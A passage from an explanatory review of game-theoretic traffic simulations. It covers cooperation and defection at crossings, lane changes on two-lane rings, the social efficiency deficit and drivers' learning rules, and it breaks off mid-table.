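Paissan and Abramson then made a core of drivers always cooperate, to represent people with a good education in traffic rules. Average speed increased steadily with the size of the core, and there was no threshold beyond which all the remaining drivers cooperated too. In the approximation, the equilibrium also moves smoothly as the core grows. When the core is half of all drivers, 62% of the other half cooperate, which brings the total to 81%. Unlike in a Stag Hunt, this gain would not last if the core's members went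 back to imitating, and the share of cooperators would fall back to 56%.

The core of cooperators raised speeds most when about half of the blocks or somewhat more held a car. The gain could be slight in light traffic, where drivers seldom meet at junctions, and in very dense traffic, where few cars can move. It was larger when crashes caused longer delays. This follows from the cost table, since the core mainly prevents crashes.

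### How much a crash costs

When crashes cause shorter delays, obeying the rules can slow traffic. *Cooperation and Defection at the Crossroads* (Abramson, Semeshenko and Iglesias, 2013) applies the same priority rule to a single crossing of two one-way streets, again with fixed shares of cooperators and defectors. Cars travel at up to five cells per step, and a crash holds both drivers at the crossing for one extra step instead of 100.

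In light and medium traffic, total flow was highest with a mixture of cooperators and defectors. When 70% of the cells held a car, flow fell steadily as cooperation increased. These measurements contradict the paper's abstract, which says that cooperation maximises flow. A dense stream of cars from the right can keep obedient drivers waiting and block their street completely, whereas a defector breaks into the stream. Abramson and colleagues suggest that drivers in very dense traffic should take turns, a strategy the model doesn't include.

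Crashes became rarer as cooperation increased, and there were none when everybody cooperated. They were most frequent in light traffic, where cars are fast, so defectors do the most damage where they are least needed to keep traffic flowing. The two models also differ in layout, so the penalty for a crash may not explain all of the disagreement between them. But treating a crash as a one-step delay leaves out injuries and repairs, and a model that counts only flow will make defection look better than it is.

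An earlier model of an unsignalled crossing does contain a social dilemma. In *Dilemma game in a traffic model with the crossing*, Zhang and Zhang (2010) assume that whenever two cars arrive together, one driver stops and the other goes. They vary how often the driver on the first street is the one who goes, and measure the average flow of the two streets. Their cars follow the Nagel-Schreckenberg rules with a top speed of five cells per step and no random braking.

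| Share of cells that hold a car | Arrangement with the highest average flow | Social dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.0625 | makes no difference | no |
| 0.0625 to 0.167 | one street always goes first | yes |
| 0.167 to 0.67 | one street goes first more often | yes |
| above 0.67 | each street goes first half of the time | no |

In the two middle ranges, drivers on the street where traffic usually waits would gain by going. Zhang and Zhang expect them to do so until drivers on each street go first half of the time, which gives the lowest flow.

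Abramson and colleagues object that this model penalises only cooperators. Two defectors never meet in it, so defecting is bound to be advantageous, and the dilemma follows from that assumption. Average flow is also an odd measure of success. It peaks at 5/12 of a car per step, at a density of 1/6. A free street at that density carries 5/6 of a car per step, so the supposed optimum consists of one street running freely and the other at a standstill. Cars in the model never change streets, so half of the drivers would never move. In a real town, people are sometimes on the priority road and sometimes not, so most of them could benefit from a fixed priority rule.

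Zhang and Zhang's dilemma disappears when the top speed is one cell per step, even though drivers have the same choices at the crossing. An equal split then gives the highest flow in moderately dense traffic too.

### Gridlock with and without defectors

In a road network, delay at one junction can spread to the next. *Influence of driver behavior* (2020) models aggressive drivers who block others when the traffic light changes, and finds that gridlock develops even when there are very few of them. Matjaž Perc's *Premature seizure of traffic flow due to the introduction of evolutionary games* (2007) also studies competing strategies, and attributes the early seizure of traffic to the evolutionary game.

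A grid can lock up without a game, so whether gridlock is premature depends on how the same road would behave without one. In Biham, Middleton and Levine's 1992 model, cars stand at random on a square lattice, some facing north and the rest east. The two groups take turns to move one site forward, and a car moves only if the site ahead is empty. The cars have no strategies and break no rules. According to *Traffic Gridlock*, simulations over the following dozen years showed traffic flowing at low densities and locking up completely at high ones. Angel and colleagues later proved, in *The Jammed Phase of the Biham-Middleton-Levine Traffic Model*, that on an infinite lattice every car eventually stops for good if the density is high enough. A model of rule-breaking on a grid can therefore attribute gridlock to defectors only at densities where traffic would otherwise keep flowing.

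### Imitation behind a slow driver

The layout of the road can also determine which driving habit spreads. Simão (2021), in *Evolution of behaviors in heterogeneous traffic models as driven annealed disorders*, models a single lane without overtaking, where drivers copy the car ahead and are more likely to do so the faster it goes. The slowest driving style takes over, even though drivers are more likely to copy faster cars.

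In one of Simão's simulations, eight types of driver have top speeds from 2 to 9 cells per step. From time to time, some drivers compare their average speed with that of the car ahead. If the two cars have been close together for most of the period, the driver behind copies the other's style with a probability equal to the front car's speed divided by the sum of the two speeds. In a queue behind a slow leader, everyone travels at the same average speed, so this probability is one half. The leader has nobody close enough to copy, so its style spreads backwards until the whole queue has it, and such a queue forms behind every slow driver. When Simão also let drivers change their styles at random on rare occasions, the population moved towards the slowest driving the model allowed.

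Payoffs have no influence on this outcome, because everyone in the queue earns the same. Simão points out that rewarding or punishing a style of driving would make no difference. The outcome does depend on the imitation rule, because drivers have to be willing to copy someone who is doing no better than they are. The Fermi rule allows this, since it also gives a one-half probability of copying when payoffs are equal. If drivers copied only those who were faster, the slow style could not spread along the queue. The single lane matters as much, since a fast driver with a second lane could leave the queue and earn more by driving faster than its leader.

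## Is lane changing a social dilemma when drivers are paid in average speed?

In Simão's model, drivers cannot leave the queue behind a slow driver. Jun Tanimoto's group at Kyushu University in Japan has simulated roads with a second lane, which lets drivers do so. In most of the group's models, a defector is a driver who changes lanes to get ahead, and a driver's payoff is the average speed of all drivers with the same strategy.

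### A lane that closes ahead

The group began by simulating a road that narrows from two lanes to one (Nakata, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2010, *Dilemma game structure hidden in traffic flow at a bottleneck*). Cooperators always drive in the first lane, which stays open, while defectors drive in whichever lane has fewer cars. Defectors in the second lane have to cut into the first just before the closure, which makes the jam there worse.

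Each driver's average speed depends on how many of the others cut in, so the game has as many players as there are cars. Tanimoto and colleagues found a Prisoner's Dilemma in fairly dense traffic, but no dilemma in free flow or in jams. Their 2009 study, which used a different driver model, also found a Prisoner's Dilemma in fairly dense traffic.

Nakata and colleagues suggest that drivers in the first lane could solve the problem by firmly refusing to let others in. If that worked, the second lane would be empty on the approach. The queue would be longer, but flow need not fall, because the narrow section can only take one lane of traffic.

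Because a closed lane is an obvious source of conflict, Tanimoto and colleagues asked in 2014 whether lane changes alone could create a social dilemma on a road without a bottleneck.

### The two-lane ring

Their road has two lanes of 500 cells each and joins up at the ends, so cars never leave and the density stays constant. Cooperators, who stay in their lane, and defectors drive forward by the same rules, a cellular automaton called the revised S-NFS model. Kukida, Tanimoto and Hagishima (2011), in *Traffic flow analysis on whether lane-change brings a social dilemma*, an earlier version of the study, give the rules in full. In each step, a car does the following:

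1. It speeds up by one cell per step, to a maximum of five, unless it is within 15 cells of a slower car.
2. It almost always limits its speed to the space that was free one step earlier, which makes it slow to pull away after a stop.
3. It limits its speed to the space that is free now. It usually counts the free cells as far as the second car ahead, since the car in between will probably move too.
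4. It may slow down by one cell per step. The probability is 99% if it is within 15 cells of a slower car, and 2% or less otherwise.
5. It slows down further if it would otherwise hit the car ahead.
6. It moves forward.

A defector wants to change lanes if, at current speeds, it would close the gap to the car ahead within one step, and if the other lane has enough space to avoid this. The change counts as safe if the gap to the new follower is at least as large as the follower's speed advantage. A change that meets this condition can still do the follower a lot of harm. For example, a car moving at three cells per step may pull out two cells in front of a car moving at five, which then has to brake at once. Kukida and colleagues chose this condition because they thought earlier models required larger gaps than real drivers do.

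### Reading a game from two curves

The researchers fix the share of cooperators before each run of these simulations, and no driver changes strategy. Kukida and colleagues raised that share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and averaged 100 runs for each setting. The researchers infer the evolution from the results, assuming that more drivers would become defectors at any share where defectors are faster than cooperators.

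In the notation of the replicator equation, with average speeds as the payoffs and ρ for the density, the flow in each lane of the ring is on average

q = ρ[xf<sub>C</sub> + (1 − x)f<sub>D</sub>].

The term in brackets is the average payoff of the whole population. Since ρ is fixed, the share of cooperators that maximizes flow also maximizes drivers' average payoff.

Suppose that ρ is 0.211, which puts 211 cars on the ring, and that the curves are f<sub>C</sub> = 3.7 + 0.4x and f<sub>D</sub> = 3.8 + 0.5x. These numbers are invented, but speeds in the simulation were of this size. The game can then be worked out in four steps:

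1. Read the ends of the curves. Here R = 4.1, S = 3.7, T = 4.3 and P = 3.8, so T > R > P > S.
2. Compare the curves at every share. Defectors are always faster, by 0.1 + 0.1x, so the share of cooperators would fall to zero.
3. Find the share with the highest flow. The average speed is 3.8 + 0.4x − 0.1x², which rises all the way to x = 1.
4. Compare the two outcomes. Drivers end up at x = 0 although x = 1 is best for them, so this is an n-person Prisoner's Dilemma.

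In the example, a driver who defects when everyone else cooperates gains 0.2 cells per step. The harm is spread across the other 210 drivers, who lose 0.4 cells per step in total but only about 0.002 each.

For other curves, Tanimoto and colleagues call the game trivial if flow is highest where drivers would end up anyway, and neutral if the share of cooperators makes no difference. Neither is a social dilemma. They also describe two near-dilemmas, in which everyone would defect but flow is highest with a mix of cooperators and defectors.

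The curves show the direction of change but not its rate, which could be very low. Under the Fermi rule with K = 1, a driver would copy someone who was 0.2 cells per step faster only 55% of the time.

### From free flow to jam

Tanimoto and colleagues show the two curves for eight densities. Flow stayed within the limits below as the share of cooperators varied.

| Density (cars per cell) | Flow (cars per lane per step) | Flow is highest when | Game |
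|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45–0.50 | share makes no difference | neutral |
| 0.141 | 0.65–0.71 | nobody cooperates | trivial |
| 0.155 | 0.70–0.78 | everybody cooperates | weak Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.179 | 0.80–0.90 | nobody cooperates | trivial |
| 0.194 | 0.82–0.91 | more than half cooperate, but not all | near-dilemma |
| 0.211 | 0.78–0.88 | everybody cooperates | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.244 | 0.73–0.83 | fewer than half cooperate | milder near-dilemma |
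| 0.6 | 0.40–0.50 | nobody cooperates | trivial |

If a cell is 7.5 metres long, as in the Nagel-Schreckenberg model, a density of 0.211 is about 28 cars per kilometre in each lane, and a density of 0.6 is 80. Defectors were faster than cooperators at every density except the lowest, so lane changing would take over at the other seven. It would reduce flow at four of those densities and increase it at three.

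The game changes back and forth between 0.141 and 0.194, and Tanimoto and colleagues don't explain why. These changes don't support strong conclusions, because cars at 0.141, 0.155 and 0.179 drive at close to full speed whatever the mix. Tanimoto and colleagues call the effect of cooperation at 0.155 subtle.

The dilemma is clearer at 0.211, but flow has a small peak at a low share of cooperators, then falls, and then rises to its maximum when everybody cooperates. A campaign that persuaded more drivers to stay in lane could therefore result in lower flow than one that persuaded fewer.

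The losses are also modest. Tanimoto and colleagues measure the strength of the dilemma as the fraction of the best flow that is lost at equilibrium. This fraction stays below 0.1 at every density, although they write that social efficiency "declines phenomenally" when everyone changes lanes.

### Why lane changes break up fast, dense traffic

The dilemma is strongest near the densities where traffic can be metastable. *Analytic studies on social dilemma structures observed in urban traffic flow* (Kukida, 2018) describes metastable traffic as a very unstable state of high flow between free and congested traffic. Cars drive fast although they are close together, and a disturbance can permanently reduce the flow. In Tanimoto and colleagues' simulation, the fundamental diagram had a metastable branch when everybody cooperated but not when everybody defected.

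The automaton's rules suggest how this happens. At a density of 0.2, the average gap is four cells. A car with that gap could not drive at five cells per step in the Nagel-Schreckenberg model, but it can in the revised S-NFS model, which counts all the free cells up to the second car ahead, or about eight. Traffic can maintain this speed only as long as nobody slows down.

When a defector pulls out just in front of a faster car, that car is within 15 cells of a slower one, so it can't speed up and will almost certainly brake. It is then slower than the car behind it, which almost certainly brakes too, and the slowdown passes back along the lane. Cars that have to stop are slow to pull away, so cars can join a jam at the back faster than they leave it at the front. The jam can then persist long after the lane changer has driven on.

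At a density of 0.1, most cars drive at full speed and have little reason to change lanes. At 0.6, there is no fast flow for lane changes to disrupt. A car that moves into a small gap in the other lane slightly raises both its own speed and the average speed of traffic, because the gap would otherwise go unused.

An independent model also links the dilemma to braking. *Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers* simulates overtaking on a single-lane road, which approximates a two-way road with almost no oncoming traffic. A dilemma again appears at intermediate densities, provided that random braking is rare. Its essential cause is that cars decelerate sharply when they finish overtaking. This kind of dilemma therefore depends on how abruptly the simulated cars brake, which a later section discusses.

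### What average speed leaves out

Kukida and colleagues had first simulated a road with open ends. Cars entered at one end and left at the other with fixed probabilities, so the number of cars could vary. With an entry probability of 0.8 and an exit probability of 0.9, defectors were always faster than cooperators, but flow was highest when everybody cooperated. Kukida and colleagues classed this as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

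But both groups were fastest when nobody cooperated and slowest when everybody did. P was therefore higher than R when measured in average speed, so the game failed the first condition for a social dilemma. The two results are compatible because flow is density times speed. With more cooperators, there were more cars on the road, and more of them got through in a given time even though each drove more slowly.

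Kukida and colleagues reply that this is a side effect of using average speed and has nothing to do with the essence of the game. They argue that average speed is still a good way to compare the two groups at the same share of cooperators, and say they know of no suitable alternative. Their argument justifies using speed to predict which strategy would spread, but it doesn't show that drivers would be better off if everybody cooperated. That depends partly on how long cars wait to enter the road, which average speed does not include.

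A ring road removes the problem because the number of cars stays the same whatever the drivers do. Kukida and colleagues recommended it too, but their reason was that the exit of an open road acts as a bottleneck and obscures the effect of lane changes.

Even on the ring, average speed captures only part of what matters to drivers. The automaton rules out collisions, and a driver who has to brake hard loses only speed. The average also hides differences within a group, such as between a defector who finds a good gap and one who never does. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues, whose model the next section covers, instead score each lane change separately.

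### Cooperators who may never overtake

If everybody cooperates in the 2014 model, nobody ever changes lanes. This does little harm in the simulation because all the cars have the same top speed. On a road with slow lorries, each lane would eventually travel at the speed of its slowest vehicle, as in Simão's queue, and some overtaking would help everybody. Even with identical cars, at five of the eight densities flow was highest when some or all drivers changed lanes. The model's "cooperation" is therefore often not best for the drivers as a group.

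Tanimoto and colleagues acknowledge this for jams, where they say lane changes benefit society as well as the driver, but they keep the labels. *Dangerous drivers foster social dilemma structures hidden behind a traffic flow* (Tanimoto, Fujiki and colleagues, 2014) instead defines cooperators as drivers who obey the rules on lane changing and speed, and defectors as drivers who ignore both to get ahead. Cooperators can therefore still overtake lawfully. The simulations again produced Prisoner's Dilemmas or near-dilemmas in metastable and denser traffic. However, drivers who break the speed limit can have a higher average speed even if they never cut anyone off, so the payoff does not separate the effect of cutting people off from that of speeding.

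In *Complex traffic flow that allows lane-changing and hampering intrinsically contains social-dilemma structures*, Iwamura and Tanimoto (2017) give the follower a choice too. Each driver either changes lanes or never does, and either speeds up or brakes when someone signals to move in ahead, which makes four strategies. A follower within seven cells of the signalling car responds by raising or lowering its speed by one cell per step. The lane changer then checks whether the gap is safe, so a follower who speeds up can block the change.

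Iwamura and Tanimoto also set the shares of the strategies by hand. For each combination of shares, they used the average speeds to calculate how the replicator dynamics would change the shares, and followed these changes to an equilibrium. The share of the most accommodating drivers, who never change lanes and brake for those who do, fell at all three densities shown.

| Density | Flow is highest when | Where drivers end up | Type of game |
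|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | little depends on the mix | — | no dilemma |
| 0.22 | all stay in lane and block others | a mixture of strategies | Chicken |
| 0.5 | some drivers change lanes | all stay in lane and block others | Prisoner's Dilemma |

At a density of 0.5, the equilibrium has the lowest flow of all. Iwamura and Tanimoto explain that lane changes are useful in such traffic because they even out the number of cars in the two lanes. Blockers gain speed by preventing this. The drivers who reduce the flow are therefore those who never change lanes, and they would have counted as cooperators in the 2014 model.

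The follower's choice also changes the game at lower densities. The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma at a density of 0.211 on the ring without blocking, but it is Chicken at 0.22 on the ring with blocking. The greatest losses at equilibrium also move to higher densities, beyond the metastable range.

These results make Nakata and colleagues' advice to refuse interruptions look risky, because blocking is associated with the highest flow in metastable traffic but the lowest flow in dense traffic. Iwamura and Tanimoto's road has no closed lane, so their results don't test the advice directly, but drivers who followed it would at least need to know how dense the traffic was.

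In *Social dilemma structure hidden behind traffic flow with route selection*, Tanimoto and Nakamura (2016) applied the approach to route choice, with defectors who consult traffic information. *Underlying social dilemmas in mixed traffic flow with lane changes* (2022) applied it to mixed traffic.

### The social efficiency deficit

A label such as "Prisoner's Dilemma" doesn't show how much drivers lose. Arefin, Kabir and colleagues (2020), in *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas*, a paper that Tanimoto co-wrote, propose a measure that works for games with any number of players and strategies:

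social efficiency deficit = best possible average payoff − average payoff at the evolutionary equilibrium.

If a game has more than one stable equilibrium, the second term is an average over all possible starting points. The three games from the section on replicator dynamics give the following values.

| Game | Best average payoff | Average payoff at equilibrium | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 2 |
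| Chicken | 3 | 5/3 | 4/3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 11/3 | 4/3 |

In the Stag Hunt, a third of the starting points lead to universal defection, with a payoff of 1, and two thirds lead to universal cooperation, with a payoff of 5. The average payoff across starting points is 11/3.

When the payoff is average speed, the deficit is also a speed. In the invented example, it is 4.1 − 3.8 = 0.3 cells per step, or 7% of the best average speed. For Tanimoto and colleagues' ring, dividing the lost flow by the density gives the deficit. At a density of 0.211, flow varied by at most 0.10 cars per step, so the deficit was no more than about 0.5 cells per step.

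*A dilemma study of the traffic flow system* applies this measure to tailgating. An aggressive driver follows closely and pressures the driver ahead, who may respond by changing lanes. The study compares several definitions of cooperators and defectors, and finds Prisoner's Dilemmas and near-dilemmas with different deficits, which it treats as the strength of the dilemma.

That description can mislead, because Arefin and colleagues use "dilemma strength" for something else. For two players, they measure it by greed and fear relative to the benefit of mutual cooperation, (T − R)/(R − P) and (P − S)/(R − P). In one of their games, mutual cooperation gives each player R and mutual defection gives each 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets R + Δ and the cooperator gets −Δ. Both measures are then Δ/R, while the deficit is R. If Δ is 1 and R rises from 2 to 4, the deficit doubles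 but the dilemma strength halves.

Arefin and colleagues conclude that policymakers should increase the deficit, because people then have more to gain from cooperating. Under the replicator equation, this alone would not help, because raising R in the game just described raises T equally. Arefin and colleagues recognise that something else must also change, such as who meets whom or whether players meet again.

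A deficit of zero also doesn't mean that the outcome is good. In Arefin and colleagues' model of vaccination, the deficit is zero when a vaccine is so ineffective or expensive that nobody takes it and the epidemic runs its course. On Tanimoto and colleagues' ring, it is zero at a density of 0.1, where nearly everyone drives at full speed, but also at 0.6, where cars average less than one cell per step and no choice of lanes would raise that average.

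## Does cooperation spread when drivers learn from the speed gained or lost at each lane change?

Drivers in the model of Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues change strategy during the simulation, unlike those in Tanimoto's simulations. Their payoff is the speed they gain or lose at a lane change, and they compare it only with their own previous payoff. Cooperation spreads mainly in synchronized flow, but the versions of the model with the most cooperation have the lowest flow there.

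### Room to brake

Guzmán Gutiérrez (2012), in *Un modelo realista para el tráfico vehicular heterogéneo*, developed an early version of the two-lane cellular automaton that moves the cars. Most earlier automata prevent collisions by letting cars brake impossibly hard, for instance from 100 km/h to a standstill in one second. Guzmán Gutiérrez limited braking to what real cars can do. In simulations, the number of lane changes then varied with density much as it does on real roads, and slow lorries did not hold up other vehicles in light traffic. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues set the speed a car loses in a one-second step to 2.5 m/s for normal braking and 5 m/s for emergency braking.

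Because cars have limited brakes, each car compares the gap ahead in each step with three safe distances: one for speeding up, one for keeping its speed and one for braking normally. Each safe distance is how far the car would travel if it took that action for one step and then braked as hard as possible, minus how far the car ahead would travel if it braked as hard as possible straight away.

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) follows one at 15 m/s. If the following car keeps its speed for one step and then brakes hard, it covers 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 50 metres. The car ahead would cover 10 + 5 = 15 metres, so the safe distance for keeping speed is 35 metres. The other two distances are about 47 and 24 metres.

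| Gap ahead | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 47 metres or more | usually speeds up by 2.5 m/s |
| 35 to 47 metres | keeps its speed, apart from rare random slowing |
| 24 to 35 metres | brakes by 2.5 m/s |
| less than 24 metres | brakes by 5 m/s |

The same distances govern lane changes. Drivers keep to the right and overtake on the left, as on Mexican and European motorways. A driver has an incentive to move left if the car could speed up only in the left lane, or would have to brake only in the right lane. The driver has an incentive to return if the car could keep its speed in either lane. The safety condition is that the car behind in the new lane must have at least the safe distance for normal braking, which is 24 metres in the example.

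In the unmodified automaton, a driver who meets both conditions changes lanes with a set probability. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues removed this probability and let drivers choose between cooperating and defecting when they change lanes.

### Two ways to change lanes

| | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Gap left for the new follower | enough for the follower to keep its speed (35 metres in the example) | enough for normal braking (24 metres) |
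| Signal before moving over | yes | no |
| Return to the right lane | as soon as the car can keep its speed there | only to get ahead |
| When another driver signals to move in | stops speeding up, and brakes by 2.5 m/s if necessary | carries on as before |

A cooperator sometimes forgoes a lane change that a defector would make, so that the follower doesn't have to brake. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues describe defectors as avoiding only collisions, but under the published rule, normal braking is still enough for the follower in the step when a defector moves in.

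A cooperating follower makes room only for a driver who signals. Defecting lane changers don't signal, so they never get this help. A lane changer who signals but finds the gap too short leaves the signal on and waits.

Each driver in this model has a probability p of cooperating, between 0.01 and 0.99, and draws a random number in each lane-change situation to decide whether to cooperate. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues count drivers with p above 0.5 as cooperators and the rest as defectors, so a driver who cooperates 51% of the time counts the same as one who cooperates 99% of the time.

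### Four ways to score a lane change

The basic payoff is the driver's change of speed during the step. For the follower, it can be −5 m/s (emergency braking), −2.5 m/s (normal braking), 0 or +2.5 m/s. A driver who is unable to make a desired lane change also receives a payoff, which may be negative if the car ahead is slow.

Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues also tested payoffs that take account of the other driver. They adapted these from rules the biologist Martin Nowak proposed to explain how cooperation can survive natural selection. *Diseño de modelos de comportamiento para conductores en tráfico vehicular* (Cortés Berrueco, 2017), a doctoral thesis on the same model, sets out all four versions. In the table, b is the lane changer's change in speed and c is the follower's.

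| Variant | Lane changer's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | b | c |
| Nowak's cooperative | b + c if both cooperate, otherwise b | b + c if both cooperate, otherwise c |
| Kin selection | b + rc | c + rb |
| Indirect reciprocity | b(1 − q) | (b + c)(1 − q) if both cooperate, otherwise c(1 − q) |

(In the first two variants, the thesis prints c instead of b for a lane changer when both drivers defect. This is probably a slip, because the text says that drivers in the natural variant receive their own gains and losses.)

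Nowak's cooperative variant represents empathy. A follower who brakes to let someone in feels good about helping, and the driver who moves in enjoys the move less because someone had to brake. If the lane changer gains 2.5 m/s and the follower loses 2.5 m/s, both payoffs are zero. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues say they can't confirm that drivers feel this way.

In biology, kin selection favours helping relatives, who share some of the helper's genes. On the road, r is the chance that two drivers know each other, for example as colleagues or neighbours. The value of r could also be high in a culture where people believe every fellow citizen has an equal right to the road. With r = 0.5, the same lane change gives the lane changer 1.25 and the follower −1.25. The model leaves out cases where recognising each other makes drivers more aggressive, such as between taxi and Uber drivers.

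Under indirect reciprocity, which works through reputation, a driver recognizes a defector with probability q, and drivers labelled cooperators defect against those they recognize. Drivers might learn who drives badly by watching others for a while, by living in a small town or through communication between vehicles. Ji, Ramezani and Levinson (2023), in *Pricing lane changes*, object to both direct and indirect reciprocity because drivers can't count on meeting again. They propose charging drivers for aggressive lane changes and paying those who give way. Their objection doesn't apply to the natural variant, in which drivers need to know nothing about each other.

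### What was lost from Nowak's rules

The idea of combining Nowak's rules with individual learning came from an earlier model without a road. Cortés-Berrueco, Gershenson and Stephens (2013), in *Self-Organization Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation with Cultural Propagation*, placed agents on a 13 by 13 grid, where they wandered and played against those they met. Cooperating had a cost of 2 and gave the other agent a benefit of 4. With these values, Nowak's payoffs for the two rules later used in the road model are as follows.

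| Rule | R | S | T | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection, r = 0.25 | 2.5 | −1 | 3.5 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Kin selection, r = 0.75 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | no dilemma |
| Indirect reciprocity, q = 0.25 | 2 | −1.5 | 3 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Indirect reciprocity, q = 0.75 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | Stag Hunt |

In both cases, the game changes when r or q passes the cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.5. Closer acquaintance removes both greed and fear, while reputation removes only greed.

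In Nowak's games, only a cooperator bears the cost, but in the road model the driver changing lanes gets b and the driver behind bears c, whether or not they cooperate. A defecting follower who has to brake for a car moving in loses speed just as a cooperating one does. Nowak's conditions for cooperation to survive therefore don't apply to the variants named after his rules.

Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues don't calculate R, S, T and P for the road either. In the natural variant, a driver's strategy affects the payoff only through what then happens in traffic, so finding these values would require measuring the average payoff for each combination of strategies. Without those averages, the simulation can show where cooperation spreads, but not whether lane changing there is a social dilemma.

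### A learning rule that sees only better or worse

After each lane-change game, a driver compares the new payoff with the previous one. If the driver cooperated and the payoff rose, p increases by 0.01, and if the payoff fell, p decreases by 0.01. For a driver who defected, the changes are reversed. Writing π<sub>t</sub> for the payoff at step t, the rule is

change in p = 0.01 × s × sgn(π<sub>t</sub> − π<sub>t−1</sub>),

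where s is 1 if the driver cooperated and −1 if the driver defected. The function sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, so the size of the difference has no effect.

| Previous payoff | New payoff | p if the driver has just cooperated | p if the driver has just defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −2.5 | rises by 0.01 | falls by 0.01 |
| −5 | +2.5 | rises by 0.01 | falls by 0.01 |
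| +2.5 | 0 | falls by 0.01 | rises by 0.01 |
| −2.5 | −2.5 | stays the same | stays the same |

The payoff is already a change of speed, so the rule compares one change of speed with another. It counts the first row as a success even though the driver is still slowing down, only less sharply than before. It counts the third row as a failure even though the driver has sped up and is now holding the higher speed.

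Speed changes are also a poor measure of how well a whole trip went. Over a long drive, a car's gains and losses of speed almost cancel out, whether it averages 40 km/h or 100 km/h, because it can't keep speeding up or slowing down. In the natural variant, a driver's total payoff depends on how many of those gains and losses occur during lane-change games, whereas Tanimoto and colleagues' payoff at least distinguishes fast drivers from slow ones.

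In 2013, Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues compared two learning rules. Under "selfish fitness", an agent checks whether its accumulated payoff rose or fell, so any loss discourages the behaviour that led to it. Under "selfish profit", the agent compares its latest payoff with the one before. With kin selection, for example, agents using selfish profit all became cooperators or all became defectors, depending on whether r was above or below the ratio of cost to benefit, while under selfish fitness the two types could coexist. The article on the road model describes selfish fitness in words but gives the formula for selfish profit.

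### Reinforcement instead of imitation

Drivers in this model learn only from their own payoffs, so the process is individual reinforcement rather than replicator dynamics. To compare the two, suppose that a driver's successive payoffs are independent, and let π<sub>C</sub> be a payoff from cooperating and π<sub>D</sub> a payoff from defecting.

If the driver did the same thing in both steps, the payoff is as likely to have risen as to have fallen, and the effects cancel on average. That leaves the cases in which the driver switched. A switch from defecting to cooperating has probability p(1 − p), and raises p if cooperating turned out better. A switch in the other direction is equally likely. It also raises p if cooperating was better, because the payoff has then fallen after a defection. On average, p therefore changes in each game by

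0.02 × p(1 − p) × [Pr(π<sub>C</sub> > π<sub>D</sub>) − Pr(π<sub>C</sub> < π<sub>D</sub>)].

This equation resembles the replicator equation, with the share of cooperators x replaced by one driver's probability p of cooperating, but the term in brackets compares how often each behaviour does better, not their average payoffs. Frequent small gains can therefore outweigh larger losses, as they can for drivers who revise their habits after every encounter. For example, if cooperating always has a payoff of 0, while defecting gains 2.5 m/s in 55% of cases and loses 5 m/s in the other 45%, p falls even though defecting loses 0.875 m/s on average.

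The assumption of independent payoffs is only roughly true. For example, a car at its top speed can't gain speed, and a car that has just braked often has room to speed up again. So the formula shows what the rule responds to, but it can't predict the simulation's results exactly.

For indirect reciprocity, every entry in the printed payoffs contains the factor 1 − q. Multiplying all of a driver's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change which of two is larger, so under this rule, values of q such as 0.25 and 0.75 would produce the same learning from the same events. They would differ only in how often drivers recognize defectors.

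When q is 1, all the printed payoffs are zero, so no driver can learn. Yet Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues present this as their highly cooperative variant. Either the program used payoffs other than the printed ones, or the high level of cooperation came from the starting values. In the standard runs, half of the drivers started with p = 0.99 and half with p = 0.45, so the average was 0.72 before any learning. The source code is public, so other researchers could check which explanation is right.

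### A short ring and a long wait

Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues simulated a ring road with two 600-metre lanes and tested 35 densities from 2 to 120 vehicles per kilometre. Top speeds varied between drivers around an average of 108 km/h. Each run began with 30,000 one-second steps, or 8.3 hours, to let the system settle. The results are averages over the next 10,000 steps and across ten runs, which hardly differed from each other.

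A car at 108 km/h goes round this ring in 20 seconds. If a lane change sets off a wave of braking, the wave travels backwards while the driver who caused it travels forwards. Assuming the wave moves at 15 km/h, a driver travelling at 54 km/h would run into it after about half a minute. On a real motorway, the driver would be far away by then. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues also tried rings of 1.2 and 1.5 kilometres, and found no significant differences in traffic or cooperation. According to the thesis, the simulation software limited the length of the road.

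They also varied the share of drivers who started as cooperators from 0% to 100%, and the final pattern was the same. This test is weaker than it looks because initial defectors had p = 0.45. Even a population with no "cooperators" began by cooperating 45% of the time, and a defector's p had to rise by only 0.06 for the driver to be counted as a cooperator. No run began with drivers who nearly always defected, so the result can't show that cooperation would arise on a road where it was rare.

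### Where cooperation spread

In the natural variant, the share of cooperators was low in light traffic, rose in synchronized flow and was low again in jams. The share dipped at around 34 vehicles per kilometre, where cooperators were much slower than defectors. Near 40 vehicles per kilometre, the two groups drove at the same speed.

Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues point out that, within synchronized flow, there were more cooperators where the average speeds of cooperators and defectors were closer. No driver in the model knows these averages, so they can't directly cause anyone to cooperate. The similar speeds could partly result from how drivers are labeled. If learning leaves many drivers with p close to 0.5, those just above and just below that cutoff get different labels but drive in almost the same way.

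At 10 to 20 vehicles per kilometre, cooperators lost speed by making room for others. Some dropped to 45 km/h, although every car could do at least 81 km/h. Cortés Berrueco mentions a possible flaw in the simulation that may explain part of this slowdown. Drivers have unlimited vision, so a cooperator may respond to the signal of a car a whole road length away, and keep slowing down if that car never moves over.

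In the other three variants, cooperation also spread in jams, but traffic in jams flowed equally poorly in all the variants, however many drivers cooperated. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues conclude that limiting the number of cars matters more than how people drive them.

In synchronized flow, the ranking of the variants depended on the measure.

| Measure | Best result | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
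| Flow | unmodified automaton | lowest in the variants with the most cooperation |
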